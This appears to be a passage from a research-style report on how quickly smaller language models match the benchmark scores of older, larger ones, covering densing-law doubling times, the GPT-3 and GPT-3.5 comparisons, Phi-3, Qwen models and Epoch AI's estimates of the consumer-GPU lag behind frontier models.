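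One reason not to treat these numbers as a refutation is that the densing law describes the highest density any model has reached, while a comparison between two generations from one developer measures that developer's progress. The table overstates the growth of the record if Qwen2.5 was below it in September 2024, and understates the growth if Qwen3 was below it in April 2025. Qwen2.5 was probably close to the record, because Qwen2.5-7B did about as well overall as Gemma-3-12B, which Google released half a year later. Qwen3 also did better than Gemma 3 at similar sizes.

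The other reason is that these doubling times come from matching scores directly between models, whereas the published rate comes from effective sizes, which magnify gains near the top of the reference curve. The same improvement could therefore look faster on the density scale than in the table. The directly matched sizes are more useful, though, for working out how small a model can do a given job.

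### Matching Llama-3.1-405B

A harder test is whether small models can catch up with a very large one. Meta released Llama-3.1-405B in July 2024. If the parameters needed halve every 3.5 months, a model should need only 3.5B to match it by July 2026. At the preprint's halving time of 95 days, it should need only 2B. These figures are lenient because Llama-3.1-405B was not at the record density when it came out, so a record-density model could already have matched it with fewer than 405B parameters.

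The number of parameters needed to reach a fixed score can't keep halving at this rate forever. If the rate held until July 2028, a model would need only about 30 million parameters to match the score, roughly the size of the second-smallest model that Xiao and colleagues trained for their reference curve.

The comparison has to use instruction-tuned models, because Alibaba's tests of base models did not include Llama-3.1-405B. Artificial Analysis has tested the tuned version, and LLMBase's *Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B* lists the results. Artificial Analysis has also tested Alibaba's small models without long reasoning. Design for Online's *Qwen3 4B 2507 Instruct* lists the results for a version from mid-2025, and LLMBase's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)* lists those for its successor from March 2, 2026. Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 4B (Reasoning)* lists the successor's scores when it reasons at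 length before answering.

Despite its name, the newer model has 4.7B parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 4B*. If the number of parameters needed to match Llama-3.1-405B halves every 3.5 months, it should have been about 9B in March 2026 and should not fall to 4.7B until early June. So Qwen3.5 4B is ahead of that rate on any test where it does at least as well as Llama-3.1-405B.

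Some of the tests in the table are new to this report. Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions written by experts, SciCode contains programming problems from scientific research, and LCR contains questions about long documents. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and Terminal-Bench Hard tests how well it carries out tasks through a computer's command line. Scores are in per cent.

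| Test | Llama-3.1-405B | Qwen3 4B 2507, no long reasoning | Qwen3.5 4B, no long reasoning | Qwen3.5 4B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 51.5 | 51.7 | 71.2 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.2 | 67.2 | – | 79.1 (Alibaba's figure) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| SciCode | 29.9 | 18.1 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| IFBench | 39.0 | – | 33.3 | 52 |
| LCR | 24.3 | – | 28.3 | 55.7 |
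| Terminal-Bench Hard | 6.8 | – | 11.4 | 18.2 |

On GPQA Diamond, density grew much faster than the published rate. A 4B model matched Llama-3.1-405B after about a year, without long reasoning. That is 6.7 halvings of the parameter count, each taking less than two months. On MMLU-Pro, the same model was still six points behind. Alibaba's Qwen team reports an MMLU-Pro score of 79.1% for Qwen3.5 4B on its model page, well above Llama-3.1-405B's. This result isn't independent, but the team's GPQA Diamond score on the same page, 76.2%, is close to the one Artificial Analysis measured with reasoning.

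SciCode is the clearest case of a small model failing to catch up. Qwen3.5 4B scores far below Llama-3.1-405B, the score hardly changed between the two small models, and reasoning at length didn't help. On IFBench, Qwen3.5 4B needs reasoning to overtake the larger model. A single growth rate can't summarize these results. By the spring of 2026, a model with under 5B parameters had caught up with Llama-3.1-405B on science questions but not on scientific programming.

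In outside tests reported in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a model from April 2025, also scores 66.1% on MMLU-Pro and 47.9% on GPQA. Both scores are below Llama-3.1-405B's in the Artificial Analysis tests, though the set-ups may differ. At the published rate, a model would still have needed about 65B parameters to match Llama-3.1-405B in April 2025, so the 8B model's lower scores don't count against the rate. Tuning can change the comparison considerably, since Alibaba's own MMLU-Pro figure for the base model is only 56.7%.

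Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) finds no growth in factual recall per parameter across 100 open models, even though density rose on reasoning benchmarks.

### Long reasoning and combined scores

Long reasoning can take a lot of extra computation. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 4B generated about 240 million tokens on the tests in the company's Intelligence Index, while Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397B parameters, generated 86 million. The small model has far fewer parameters to store, but because the large one uses only 17B parameters for each token, the small one still needed about three-quarters as much computation to generate its answers.

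Xiao and colleagues anticipated this problem and propose in the preprint that density should eventually compare effective and actual computation during use, instead of parameter counts. Their published growth rate doesn't include this change.

Turning long reasoning off doesn't fully remove the difference. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that, in non-reasoning mode, Qwen3.5 27B generated 25 million tokens and Google's Gemma 4 31B generated 7.1 million. Gemma 4 31B still scored 32 on the index in that mode. A year earlier, its predecessor Gemma 3, which also doesn't reason at length, had scored 10. So small models have improved a great deal even when they answer briefly.

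Small models seem to catch up with older, larger ones more easily on combined scores than on individual tests. LLMBase lists Llama-3.1-405B at 17.4 on the Intelligence Index. In March 2026, Qwen3.5 2B, which has 2.3B parameters, scored 16 with reasoning. It nearly matched the older model with less than a hundredth of the parameters, and about a quarter of the number that the published rate would require at that date. However, the index includes tests of using software tools and acting over many steps, and developers trained models for such tasks much more in 2026 than in 2024. On τ²-Bench, a simulated customer-service test in the index, Llama-3.1-405B scored 19% and Qwen3.5 4B scored 87.7% without long reasoning.

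Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in the index on June 16, 2026, and gave more weight to tasks that require acting over many steps, so scores from before and after that date aren't comparable. The comparison above assumes that LLMBase's figure comes from the earlier version.

Other models under 3.5B have since done better than Qwen3.5 2B. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* gives MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2.6B parameters, a score of 221 on a newer combined scale, compared with 177 for Qwen3.5 2B with reasoning. The list doesn't include Llama-3.1-405B, so it doesn't show whether MiniCPM5-2B matches that model. But the higher score makes it likely that a model within the 3.5B limit can match Llama-3.1-405B on a broad average of tests if allowed to reason at length.

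On the Intelligence Index, the doubling time also depends heavily on the score at which models are compared. The mid-2025 reasoning version of Qwen3 4B scored 18. In the Qwen3.5 generation, released about seven months later, a model would need roughly 2.6B parameters for that score, judging by the 2B and 4B models on either side of that size. This gives a doubling time of about a year. At a score of about 30, the doubling time is much shorter. The largest Qwen3 model of mid-2025 scored 30 with 235B parameters, and Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.5 9B a score of 32. The doubling time is about a month and a half if we count total parameters, and more than five months if we count only the 22B parameters that the older model uses for each token.

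### When the larger model's size is unknown

Many claims about small models compare them with GPT-4 or GPT-4o, whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed. These comparisons can show how long it took for a small model to reach a given score, but not how many times smaller the model is.

Even if the claims are only about matching scores, they depend heavily on the test. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, none of the dense base models from 0.6B to 32B reached the 86.4% that GPT-4 had scored on MMLU two years earlier. Qwen3-32B scored 83.6%, and the older Qwen2.5-72B scored 86.1%. In the outside test mentioned above, Qwen3-8B scored 82.4% after tuning. So small models approached GPT-4's MMLU score but didn't match it, while much smaller ones were improving rapidly at competition mathematics.

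The same thing has happened with GPT-5. Artificial Analysis reported in April 2026 that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting on the Intelligence Index, where both scored 42. Despite the equal totals, Qwen3.5 27B was well ahead on tasks that require acting over many steps and far behind on a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, where it scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10.

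Estimates of the missing sizes differ too much to solve the problem. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o has around 200B parameters, while Li inferred 720B from factual recall. If an 8B model matched GPT-4o's score after a year, the doubling time would be 2.6 months with Epoch AI's figure and 1.8 months with Li's.

The uncertainty is even greater for newer models. Li's method gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. In a LessWrong post on the method, Benjamin and Lawrence corrected the scoring and removed ambiguous questions, which lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They consider even the corrected figure unreliable. The two estimates differ by 2.7 doublings, or more than nine months of growth at the published rate.

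## How quickly did 7B and 3B models reach the scores of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5?

People often cite small models that matched GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 as evidence of quick improvement. GPT-3.5 was the model behind ChatGPT when it launched in November 2022. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 but never that of GPT-3.5, so only the matches with GPT-3 can be used to calculate a doubling time.

### Matching GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. That September, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU and tested four sizes of GPT-3 on it. The 175B version scored 43.9%, while the 13B version scored 26.0%, about the same as guessing.

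For more than two years, most developers of large models kept making them larger. Hoffmann and colleagues listed five of the largest dense models of early 2022, which had 137B to 530B parameters. Most were trained on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was. In February 2023, Meta instead overtrained models with 7B and 13B parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, to make them cheap to run (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). LLaMA-13B scored 46.9% on MMLU, slightly more than GPT-3, while LLaMA-7B scored only about 35%.

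Meta's Llama 2 7B caught up with GPT-3 in July 2023, scoring 45.3% (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The parameter count had fallen 25-fold in 38 months, or 4.6 halvings, so capability per parameter doubled about every 8 months. Using LLaMA-13B as the later model instead gives a doubling time of about 9 months.

These figures are for MMLU. On other tests, the smallest LLaMA model to match GPT-3 was a different one. The table uses the scores in the LLaMA paper, which took GPT-3's results from OpenAI. The time span is the 33 months between the releases of GPT-3 and LLaMA.

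| Smallest LLaMA model that matches GPT-3 | Tests | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), ARC Easy (school science), RACE (reading comprehension) | at most 7.0 months |
| 13B | MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), ARC Challenge | 8.8 months |
| 33B | PIQA (everyday physics), OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 13.6 months |

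The doubling times in the first row are upper limits because Meta didn't train a LLaMA model smaller than 7B. On BoolQ, LLaMA-7B beat GPT-3 by 16 points, so a model well under 7B could probably have matched GPT-3. On some other benchmarks, the LLaMA size that counts as matching GPT-3 is close to arbitrary. LLaMA-7B missed GPT-3's WinoGrande score by a tenth of a point, and on OpenBookQA, GPT-3 and the three smallest LLaMA models all scored within about two points of each other.

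Even on a single test, the result can depend on how many worked examples the prompt includes. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. With no worked examples, LLaMA-7B scored 16.8% and GPT-3 scored 14.6%. With 64 examples, GPT-3 was ahead, at 29.9% against 26.1%. So by February 2023 a 7B model had caught up with GPT-3 on this test with no examples, but not with 64.

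### Matching GPT-3.5

Mistral AI released Mistral 7B in September 2023, two months after Meta released Llama 2. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), Mistral 7B beat Llama 2 13B on every benchmark its developers used. A doubling time calculated from these two models would be under three months, but it would mostly measure the difference between the two companies.

Seven months later, Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) made the best-known claim to have matched GPT-3.5. It described the overall performance of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8B model small enough to run on an iPhone 14, as rivalling GPT-3.5's. The table gives scores in per cent for the three Phi-3 models, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, all of which Microsoft tested with the same internal tool. GSM8K has school maths problems, MedQA has medical exam questions, AGIEval has questions from exams such as college admission tests,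 and TriviaQA has trivia questions.

| Test | Mistral 7B | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Phi-3-small (7B) | Phi-3-medium (14B) | GPT-3.5 | Smallest Phi-3 that matches GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.4 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 3.8B |
| BBH | 57.3 | 71.7 | 79.1 | 81.4 | 68.3 | 3.8B |
| MMLU | 61.7 | 68.8 | 75.7 | 78.0 | 71.4 | 7B |
| MedQA | 50.0 | 53.8 | 65.4 | 69.9 | 63.4 | 7B |
| HumanEval | 28.0 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 14B |
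| AGIEval | 35.1 | 37.5 | 45.1 | 50.2 | 48.4 | 14B |
| TriviaQA | 75.2 | 64.0 | 58.1 | 73.9 | 85.8 | none |

Phi-3-mini's 69% on MMLU, the score people usually quote, is 2.6 points below GPT-3.5's. The 7B model reaches GPT-3.5's score. On the report's other tests and MMLU combined, Phi-3-mini beat GPT-3.5 on 7 and lost on 14, excluding TruthfulQA, where GPT-3.5's score is identical to its TriviaQA score and may be a misprint. It is fair to say that Phi-3-mini rivals GPT-3.5, but "matches" would be too strong.

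The required size differs by nearly a factor of four between GSM8K and HumanEval, even though all the models came from the same developer at the same time. The results differ most between MMLU and TriviaQA. Phi-3-mini has about half as many parameters as Mistral 7B and scores 7 points higher on MMLU, but 11 points lower on TriviaQA. Microsoft had removed some purely factual pages from the training data, such as those giving the result of a football match, to leave a small model more capacity for reasoning. Factual recall is also weak in the 7B model of the Phi-3 series, which scores lower on TriviaQA than the 3.8B one.

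Microsoft also mentions that putting two hash signs before the word "Question" noticeably improves Phi-3-mini's results on many of these tests. Microsoft did not make this change for the published scores, but its effect shows that a gap of two or three points, like the one on MMLU, could depend on the prompt.

Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6B parameters, followed in July 2024. Google announced that the model ranked above every version of GPT-3.5 in visitors' votes on LMArena, but it scored only a little over 50% on MMLU, about 20 points below GPT-3.5. Visitors may well have preferred its answers without testing its knowledge. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, some research suggests that a model's LMArena ranking may also partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

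In September 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 65.6% on MMLU in the company's own tests. That was slightly below the score of Phi-3-mini, which has 0.7B more parameters and which Microsoft had also tuned for chat. Neither model had reached GPT-3.5's MMLU score by then, and nor had Gemma 2 2B.

### Why GPT-3.5 gives no doubling time

Some accounts give a size for GPT-3.5. IEEE Spectrum, for instance, reported that Phi-3-mini rivalled GPT-3.5 "(175 billion parameters)". That is GPT-3's published size, which may have been carried over to the newer model. Microsoft's own table gives only a version number for GPT-3.5, though it gives a size for nearly every other model.

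The doubling time depends heavily on the guess for GPT-3.5's size. Phi-3-mini appeared 17 months after ChatGPT. If GPT-3.5 had 175B parameters, the size fell 46-fold and the doubling time is 3.1 months. If it had 20B, the size fell about 5-fold and the doubling time is 7.1 months.

The starting date is uncertain as well, because OpenAI used the name GPT-3.5 for a series of models. Microsoft tested version 1106, from November 2023, five months before Phi-3-mini. OpenAI could have changed the size between versions without telling anyone. If the tested version had 175B parameters and we count from November 2023, the doubling time would be about one month. Because calculations can give anywhere from one to seven months, the GPT-3.5 comparisons can't establish a rate per parameter. They do show that a 3.8B model caught up with GPT-3.5 on a few reasoning tests within a year and a half of ChatGPT's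 release.

### The pairs side by side

The table lists these cases and adds the pairs used in the next part. Where the newer model scored much higher than the older one, it could have been smaller and still matched it.

| Older model | Newer model | Comparison | Size ratio | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175B (May 2020) | LLaMA-13B (Feb 2023) | MMLU: 43.9, 46.9 | 13 | 33 | 8.8 months |
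| GPT-3, 175B (May 2020) | Llama 2 7B (July 2023) | MMLU: 43.9, 45.3 | 25 | 38 | 8.2 months |
| PaLM, 540B (Apr 2022) | Phi-3-mini, 3.8B (Apr 2024) | MMLU: both above 60 | 142 | 24 | 3.4 months |
| Chinchilla, 70B (Mar 2022) | Phi-3-mini, 3.8B (Apr 2024) | MMLU: 67.6, 68.8 | 18 | 25 | 5.9 months |
| LLaMA-65B (Feb 2023) | Phi-3-mini, 3.8B (Apr 2024) | MMLU: both above 60 | 17 | 14 | 3.4 months |
| Mistral 7B (Sept 2023) | Phi-3-mini, 3.8B (Apr 2024) | MMLU: 61.7, 68.8 | 1.8 | 7 | 7.9 months |
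| Mistral 7B (Sept 2023) | Qwen2.5-3B (Sept 2024) | MMLU: 61.7, 65.6 | 2.3 | 12 | 10.2 months |
| GPT-3.5, size unpublished (Nov 2022) | Phi-3-mini, 3.8B (Apr 2024) | MMLU: 71.4, 68.8 | unknown | 17 | none |
| GPT-3.5, size unpublished (Nov 2022) | Gemma 2 2B (July 2024) | LMArena: Gemma ahead | unknown | 20 | none |

The doubling times range from 3.4 to 10.2 months, even though every pair for which one can be calculated uses the same test. The 10.2-month figure is misleading because Qwen2.5-3B was larger than necessary to reach Mistral 7B's score. Alibaba also released Qwen2.5-1.5B in September 2024, and it scored 60.9%, within a point of Mistral 7B. If that model counts as a match, the doubling time falls to 5.4 months.

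### The 142-fold reduction

Conversely, progress looks too fast when the older model is larger than necessary. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) has this problem because its 142-fold reduction in parameters starts from PaLM instead of Chinchilla. Scientific American repeated the comparison.

Chinchilla came out about a week before PaLM and scored 67.5% on MMLU (the figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' abstract; their results table gives 67.6%). They compare this with a survey in which 73 forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%. Chinchilla beat that forecast more than a year early.

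The AI Index chart runs from PaLM through LLaMA-65B, Llama 2 34B and Mistral 7B to Phi-3-mini, but omits Chinchilla. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the omission, and on the next page of the report it lists Chinchilla among Google's 2022 models. Chinchilla's lack of public availability can't be the reason, since PaLM wasn't publicly available at release either.

Chinchilla and Phi-3-mini have almost the same score, so the doubling time of about 6 months between them doesn't depend on the 60% threshold. Both would meet any threshold up to 67%, whereas Mistral 7B would miss a 62% threshold. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because Phi-3-mini is a chat model and Chinchilla is a base model.

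DeepMind's Gopher, released in December 2021 with 280B parameters, scored 60.0% on MMLU, so a threshold of "above 60%" only just excludes it. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a score near 60% has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, and Gopher's score is practically the same as one that would qualify. The doubling time from Gopher to Phi-3-mini is 4.5 months. Three starting models published within about four months of each other therefore give doubling times of 3.4, 4.5 and 5.9 months.

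The reduction was also uneven, which a single average hides. The size of the smallest model above 60% fell only from 70B parameters in March 2022 to 65B in February 2023, then fell 17-fold in the 14 months to Phi-3-mini. That later drop again gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, which matches the AI Index figure by coincidence. It is also close to the rate in the densing-law preprint, whose main trend also begins with the first LLaMA models.

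Part of the improvement since LLaMA probably came from open models catching up with closed ones. LLaMA-65B was almost as large as Chinchilla and trained on as many tokens, yet Touvron and colleagues found that it scored a few points lower on MMLU. They suggest this may be because Meta used only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the other developers used up to 2 terabytes of books. The 6-month figure avoids counting this catching up as progress because it starts from the best model of its size, whether open or closed.

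### Was GPT-3 as small as it could have been?

The same objection applies to GPT-3. In their MMLU paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, an 11B model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets. It scored 48.9%, five points more than GPT-3 and more than Llama 2 7B would score three years later. Judged by MMLU alone, an 11B model had already passed GPT-3 in 2020, and it took until 2023 for a 7B model to do so.

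UnifiedQA specialized in answering questions, while GPT-3 could also write, translate and pick up new tasks from a few examples. That is a good reason to exclude UnifiedQA when measuring how fast general-purpose models shrank. But MMLU doesn't measure the broader abilities that made GPT-3 valuable, so a 7B model with the same score may not match GPT-3 in those abilities.

GPT-3 was also too large for the amount of computation used to train it, even as a general-purpose model. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model of that size should have had at least 3.7 trillion. Its training took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations (6 × 175 billion × 300 billion). For the 5.76 × 10^23 operations used to train Gopher, they estimate a best size of 67B parameters, and the best size grows with the square root of computation. By that rule, GPT-3's computation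 would have suited a model of about 50B parameters, trained on roughly 1 trillion tokens.

If we start from 50B parameters instead of 175B, the size fell only 7-fold by the time of Llama 2 7B, and the doubling time is about 13 months instead of 8. The 175B figure is still the right starting point for measuring how fast the available models shrank, because in 2020 nobody had worked out that smaller models and more text would make better use of the computation, and discovering it was real progress. Using the past rate to predict the next few years requires more care, because developers can correct the mistake of training too large a model on too little text only once.

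### Why the early densing-law rate is faster

If anything, a doubling time of 8 months is too short. Yet Xiao and colleagues found an even shorter one, 4.7 months, for the period before ChatGPT, also using MMLU and starting with GPT-3. At that rate, a model with about 2B parameters should have matched GPT-3 by November 2022. Eight months later, the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7B parameters, only just matched GPT-3.

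The most likely explanation is that density can rise without any model getting smaller at a fixed score. Chinchilla had 40% of GPT-3's parameters, only 1.3 halvings in 22 months, but it scored 67.6% compared with GPT-3's 43.9%. The density calculation converts those extra points into a larger effective size. With the invented constants from the worked example, effective size rises from 2.4B for GPT-3 to 17B for Chinchilla, and density rises from 0.014 to 0.24, doubling every 5.3 months. About two-thirds of that growth comes from the higher score.

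This explanation is an inference, because Xiao and colleagues show the models behind their earlier trend only in a chart and don't discuss them individually, but it fits what developers were doing at the time. Until LLaMA, they were mostly trying to beat GPT-3 with models of 70B or more, and few were trying to match it with a 7B model. The date of a match depends on when somebody trains a model of the right size, which can be well after it first becomes possible. This delay lengthens the 8-month figure, which is the opposite of the effect of GPT-3's excess size.

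Llama 2 7B was also some way behind the best 7B models of 2023. Mistral 7B, released two months later, scored about 16 points higher on MMLU. With the same invented constants, the doubling time from GPT-3 is 7.9 months when measured to Llama 2 7B and 6.1 months when measured to Mistral 7B.

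## How soon do frontier scores run on a consumer graphics card?

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that open models running on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The best such card at the time, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500.

### Which models fit on one card

A model runs at full speed on a graphics card only if all its parameters fit in the card's own memory. To find the largest model that fits, Epoch AI added up three quantities:

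memory needed = weights + key-value cache + overhead

With the 4-bit storage that Epoch's researchers assumed, the weights take 0.54 bytes per parameter. The key-value cache holds intermediate results for every token so far, so it grows with the length of the text. The researchers estimated that the cache takes 6.6 gibibytes (GiB, a unit 7% larger than a gigabyte) for 8,000 tokens, and they allowed another 2 GiB for overhead.

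By this calculation, the RTX 4090 has 22.4 GiB of memory. A 27B model just fits, since it needs 13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 GiB. The RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB, enough for about 40B parameters. The analysis therefore includes models of up to 28B parameters in the RTX 4090 period and up to 40B in the RTX 5090 period. For mixture-of-experts models, the limit applies to total parameters.

These limits are on the high side for models that reason at length. Epoch AI notes that such models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase the cache to about 15 GiB. That would leave room for roughly 25B parameters on an RTX 5090 and 11B on an RTX 4090. The cache can be made smaller, but otherwise a 32B reasoning model may not have room for the long answers it needs to reach its score.

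Epoch AI's researchers collected the scores from Artificial Analysis, their own database and the developers, not from models running on these cards. Artificial Analysis tests full-precision versions on servers, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The post estimates that a 4-bit version usually scores one to three points lower on the company's Intelligence Index. In the data Epoch AI used, the frontier rose 39 points in 15 months on an earlier version of that index, so a three-point drop would add only about a month to the lag.

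### The lag on four measures

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record scores of frontier models over time and another to the record scores of models that fit on a consumer graphics card. The lag is the average horizontal distance between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
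| LMArena | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags are not independent, because the Intelligence Index included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The LMArena lag was shrinking, because small models gained about 125 rating points a year and frontier models about 80. In August 2025, the best small model was rated 1,382 and GPT-5 was rated 1,461. That difference implies visitors would prefer GPT-5 about 61% of the time.

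Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The lag is longer on LMArena, which fits this warning, although visitors' preferences there also depend on style.

On GPQA Diamond, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on December 5, 2024, and EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on July 15, 2025. That lag of 222 days, or 7.3 months, is almost exactly the average. The one-point difference in their scores is only about two of the benchmark's 198 questions.

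EXAONE also needs the larger card. The best model under 28B in the data, Microsoft's 15B Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, scored 68.9%. In August 2025, eight months after o1 came out, an RTX 4090 therefore still couldn't run a model that matched o1's score.

The same calculation for other frontier models gives very different lags. The table uses the GPQA Diamond scores in Epoch's data and applies the size limit for each period.

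| Frontier model | First model on a card to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 31% (June 2023) | Phi-3-medium 14B, 33% (Apr 2024) | 10.3 months |
| Claude 2, 35% (July 2023) | Gemma 2 27B, 36% (June 2024) | 11.5 months |
| GPT-4 preview, 42% (Nov 2023) | Phi-4 15B, 57.5% (Dec 2024) | 13.2 months |
| Claude 3 Opus, 47% (Feb 2024) | Phi-4 15B, 57.5% (Dec 2024) | 9.4 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 54% (June 2024) | Phi-4 15B, 57.5% (Dec 2024) | 5.7 months |
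| o1-mini, 60% (Sept 2024) | DeepSeek's R1-distilled Qwen 32B, 62% (Jan 2025) | 4.3 months |
| o1, 75% (Dec 2024) | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 74% (July 2025) | 7.3 months |

DeepSeek's 32B model came out about a week before the RTX 5090 went on sale, so the 4.3-month figure is slightly too low. The larger differences depend on when someone happened to release a strong small model. Phi-4 overtook three generations of frontier models on the same day, one 13 months old and another less than six. The average of about seven months is a fair summary of the period but a poor guide to how long any particular score will take.

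### Why a lag is not a rate per parameter

A lag reflects the difference in size between two models as well as the growth in density. If density grows steadily and frontier models keep up with it, then:

lag = doubling time × log2(frontier model's size / card's limit)

The lag changes whenever frontier models change in size or consumer cards change in memory, even if density keeps growing at the same rate. If a card with more memory raises the limit from 28B to 40B parameters, the parameter count needs about half a halving less to fit. With the densing law's doubling time of 3.5 months, that shortens the lag by about 1.8 months.

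Epoch's data shows this effect. Qwen2.5 32B matched Claude 3 Opus on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, but its 33B parameters exceeded the 28B limit. If the RTX 5090 had already been on sale, the lag behind Claude 3 Opus would have been 6.6 months instead of 9.4.

The formula can give an unreliable doubling time, as GPT-4's lag shows. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. Phi-3-medium has 14 billion, 129 times fewer, or seven halvings. It matched GPT-4's GPQA Diamond score after 10.3 months, so the parameter count needed for that score would have halved every month and a half, more than twice as fast as the densing law claims.

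Besides the unconfirmed size, the result is uncertain because GPT-4's GPQA Diamond score is close to chance. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and GPT-4's 31% is only about 12 more correct answers. Random variation of about three points is normal on a test this short. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 30% and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 26%. In this range, equal scores are weak evidence that two models are equally capable. On LMArena, GPT-4 was 74 points ahead of Phi-3-medium, so visitors would be expected to prefer it about 60% of the time.

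A lag in months also depends on how quickly the frontier moves. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The frontier has risen by 14 points a year on this scale since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models that don't reason at length have risen by 6. A model that is 8 points behind is 7 months behind at the faster pace and 16 months behind at the slower one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the frontier began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, in the middle of the period that the graphics-card analysis covers. Small models had to improve faster after that date to keep the lag from growing.

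There is a way to get a rate per parameter from lags without knowing the frontier model's size. One can take two small models that matched the same frontier model at different dates:

doubling time = (longer lag − shorter lag) / log2(larger small model / smaller small model)

EXAONE 4.0 32B came within a point of o1's GPQA Diamond score after 7.3 months. Qwen3.5 4B, which has 4.7B parameters, scored 77.1% in March 2026, 14.9 months after o1. Qwen3.5 4B is 6.8 times smaller than EXAONE, or 2.8 halvings, and took 7.6 months longer, so capability per parameter doubled every 2.7 months. This estimate is more reliable than the one from GPT-4 because the sizes of both small models are public and their scores are far above guessing. But it applies only to GPQA Diamond with long reasoning, where small models have improved unusually quickly.

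### Frontier models became smaller too

In a December 2024 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil wrote that the parameter count of frontier models had grown about a thousandfold from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and then another tenfold to GPT-4. If that growth had continued, the best models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil argued that they had instead shrunk to around a tenth of GPT-4's size.

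Erdil estimates the size of closed models from their speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with a model of the cost of running scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips. He concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200B parameters, but that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

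Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower than GPT-4o, at about 60 tokens per second, and cost more, at $15 per million output tokens, so Erdil guessed it was larger, at 400B. Both estimates rely on the unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. If GPT-4 was half that size, an eighth of it would be about 110B.

Open models provide firmer evidence because anyone can count their parameters. According to Epoch AI, the two best open models at the time were Mistral Large 2, with 123B parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70B. Both did better overall than the original GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

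The lag is shorter when the frontier model is smaller. A model with 200B parameters instead of 1.8 trillion needs 3.2 fewer halvings in size to fit on a card, which saves 11 months if density doubles every 3.5 months. On GPQA Diamond, a model running on a consumer card matched GPT-4 after 10.3 months and GPT-4o after 7.0. GPT-4o's smaller size could more than account for this difference, so the shorter lag need not mean that density was growing faster.

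Confusing GPT-4o's size with GPT-4's can also inflate a growth rate. In 2026, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz claimed a "450x compression in 23 months" in the parameters needed to match GPT-4o on HumanEval, based on Google's Gemma 4 E4B. If that model counts as 4B, as its name suggests, the claim implies that GPT-4o had 1.8 trillion parameters, the figure usually given for GPT-4. With Erdil's estimate of 200B for GPT-4o, the reduction is 50-fold and the doubling time rises from 2.6 months to 4.1.

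Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. Part of the shrinking came from the one-time switch to Chinchilla's ratio of text to parameters. He gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

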